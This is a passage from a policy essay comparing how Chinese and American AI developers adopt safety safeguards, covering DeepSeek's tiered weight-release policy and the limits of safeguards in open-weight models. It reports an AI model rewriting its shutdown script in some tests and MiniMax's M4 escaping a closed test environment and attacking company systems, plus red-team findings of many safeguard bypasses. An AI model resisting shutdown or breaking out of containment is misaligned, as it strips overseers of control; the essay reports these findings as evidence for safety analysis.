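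Outsiders can tell real adoption of a standard from a promise only if they can check whether companies follow it. They can easily see whether a company has published test results. It is much harder to find out whether the company tested carefully, and harder still to find out whether it would have cancelled a release if the results had been bad.

### How far safeguards have spread

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, which is good evidence that Moonshot had not adopted effective safeguards. The American models were tested with their outer safeguards off, so the test does not fairly compare them with Kimi K3.

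The nonprofit SaferAI made a more direct comparison. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. American safeguards are also uneven. The nonprofit Far.ai tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found hundreds of ways around their safeguards, each of which worked on many kinds of request.

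Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. The count also gives every release the same weight, whether it is a minor early model or Kimi K3.

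Independent safety ratings of AI companies do not divide neatly by country. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to three of nine companies: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Mistral came last even though the EU has some of the world's strictest AI rules. But the index came out in July, a month before the European Commission could enforce its rules for the largest models, so the index is a poor test of those rules. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of five other companies, two American and three Chinese.

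The ratings partly measure openness. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that seven reviewers relied largely on public information and on a survey that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. Those four included all three companies with failing grades. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing could score badly, though outsiders would also have no reason to trust it.

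### DeepSeek's new policy

The clearest sign of change came on December 3, 2026, when DeepSeek published a policy for managing catastrophic risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will compare each new model with existing ones separately for each kind of risk. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the resulting tiers.

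| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass a safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At the frontier or beyond | Written evidence of a sufficient safety margin, and the committee's approval |

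TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek must also test models without the safeguards that run on its own servers, because people who download the weights won't have those safeguards. Permission to offer a model online does not cover publishing its weights. These rules are sensible and address a weakness that many American policies could ignore because the companies that wrote them sell closed models.

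The tiers have a serious flaw, however, because they depend on what other companies have released rather than on how much harm a model could do. If Chinese models stay about seven months behind, DeepSeek's will seldom reach L3, and a model that could help with serious cyberattacks might face only the L2 conditions. If a less careful company publishes a dangerous model first, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek drops to L1. This makes some sense, since attackers who already have the stronger model gain little from the weaker one, but it lets the least careful developer of open models loosen the conditions on DeepSeek's models. The absolute red lines in the policy could prevent that if DeepSeek applies them strictly to every tier.

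DeepSeek handles enforcement itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management, legal, product and other teams, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek has not yet shown that the committee would block a model the company wanted to publish.

Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, has already restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and will offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. In MiniMax's own tests, M4 had found serious, previously unknown software flaws, broken out of a closed test environment and attacked the company's systems. MiniMax's restriction resembles Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos eight months earlier.

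### Why copied safeguards may not last

Some safeguards run on the developer's servers, where they screen requests and answers or check for suspicious customers. They don't protect a copy that someone downloads and runs elsewhere. Other safeguards, such as a learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests, are part of the model itself. Anyone with the weights can change the parameters that store this tendency, so a skilled user can weaken or remove it, and the developer can't repair that copy afterwards.

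Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, tested a DeepSeek model with and without the safeguards on the provider's servers. The model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40 percent of tests without the safeguards and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download the model and run it themselves don't get these safeguards.

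If Moonshot or Z.ai copied every American safeguard, customers of their online services would be safer, but the safeguards might only briefly delay criminals who have the model weights. For open-weight models, the decision whether to publish the weights therefore protects more than any refusals the developer trains into the model beforehand. The most promising alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues consider this currently the hardest safeguard to remove, and recommend more research on making models permanently forget dangerous knowledge. Filtering probably works better against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software has already learned much of what it needs to attack it.

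### Does a careful leader pull its competitors along?

Amodei founded Anthropic partly on the idea of a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push others to match them. Competitors can adopt the company's published methods, and the public can use its risk analyses to demand more from everyone. Amodei puts particular weight on hiring, and asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

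He acknowledges that a careful company influences its competitors most when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but he is judging his own company and doesn't count how often competitors followed it.

The American record is mixed. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and by May 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar ones. The timing supports Amodei, though governments were also asking for such policies. By July 2026, however, Axios was reporting that companies had retreated from their safety pledges. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic itself gradually dropped earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. xAI still got a failing grade, although it competes with Anthropic for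 many of the same researchers and customers. Companies seem to follow good examples when doing so requires little sacrifice or attracts talent, but not when a large contract is at stake.

Most of these forces are weaker across borders. Few engineers in Hangzhou are choosing between DeepSeek and Anthropic, and Anthropic does not offer its models in China. Many foreign customers choose Chinese models because they are cheap and open. Published methods and public embarrassment can still influence Chinese developers, but slowly. DeepSeek's policy came more than three years after Anthropic's, while its models have usually been months behind.

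DeepSeek published its policy three days after Amodei's second essay, which is probably too little time to write 12 pages of rules and set up a committee. The policy takes some of its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Leaders of both organizations also sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, alongside Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Western ideas may have reached DeepSeek through Chinese researchers who had adapted them for Chinese companies. If so, an American developer might influence its Chinese competitors more by helping those researchers test and improve its methods than by setting an example.
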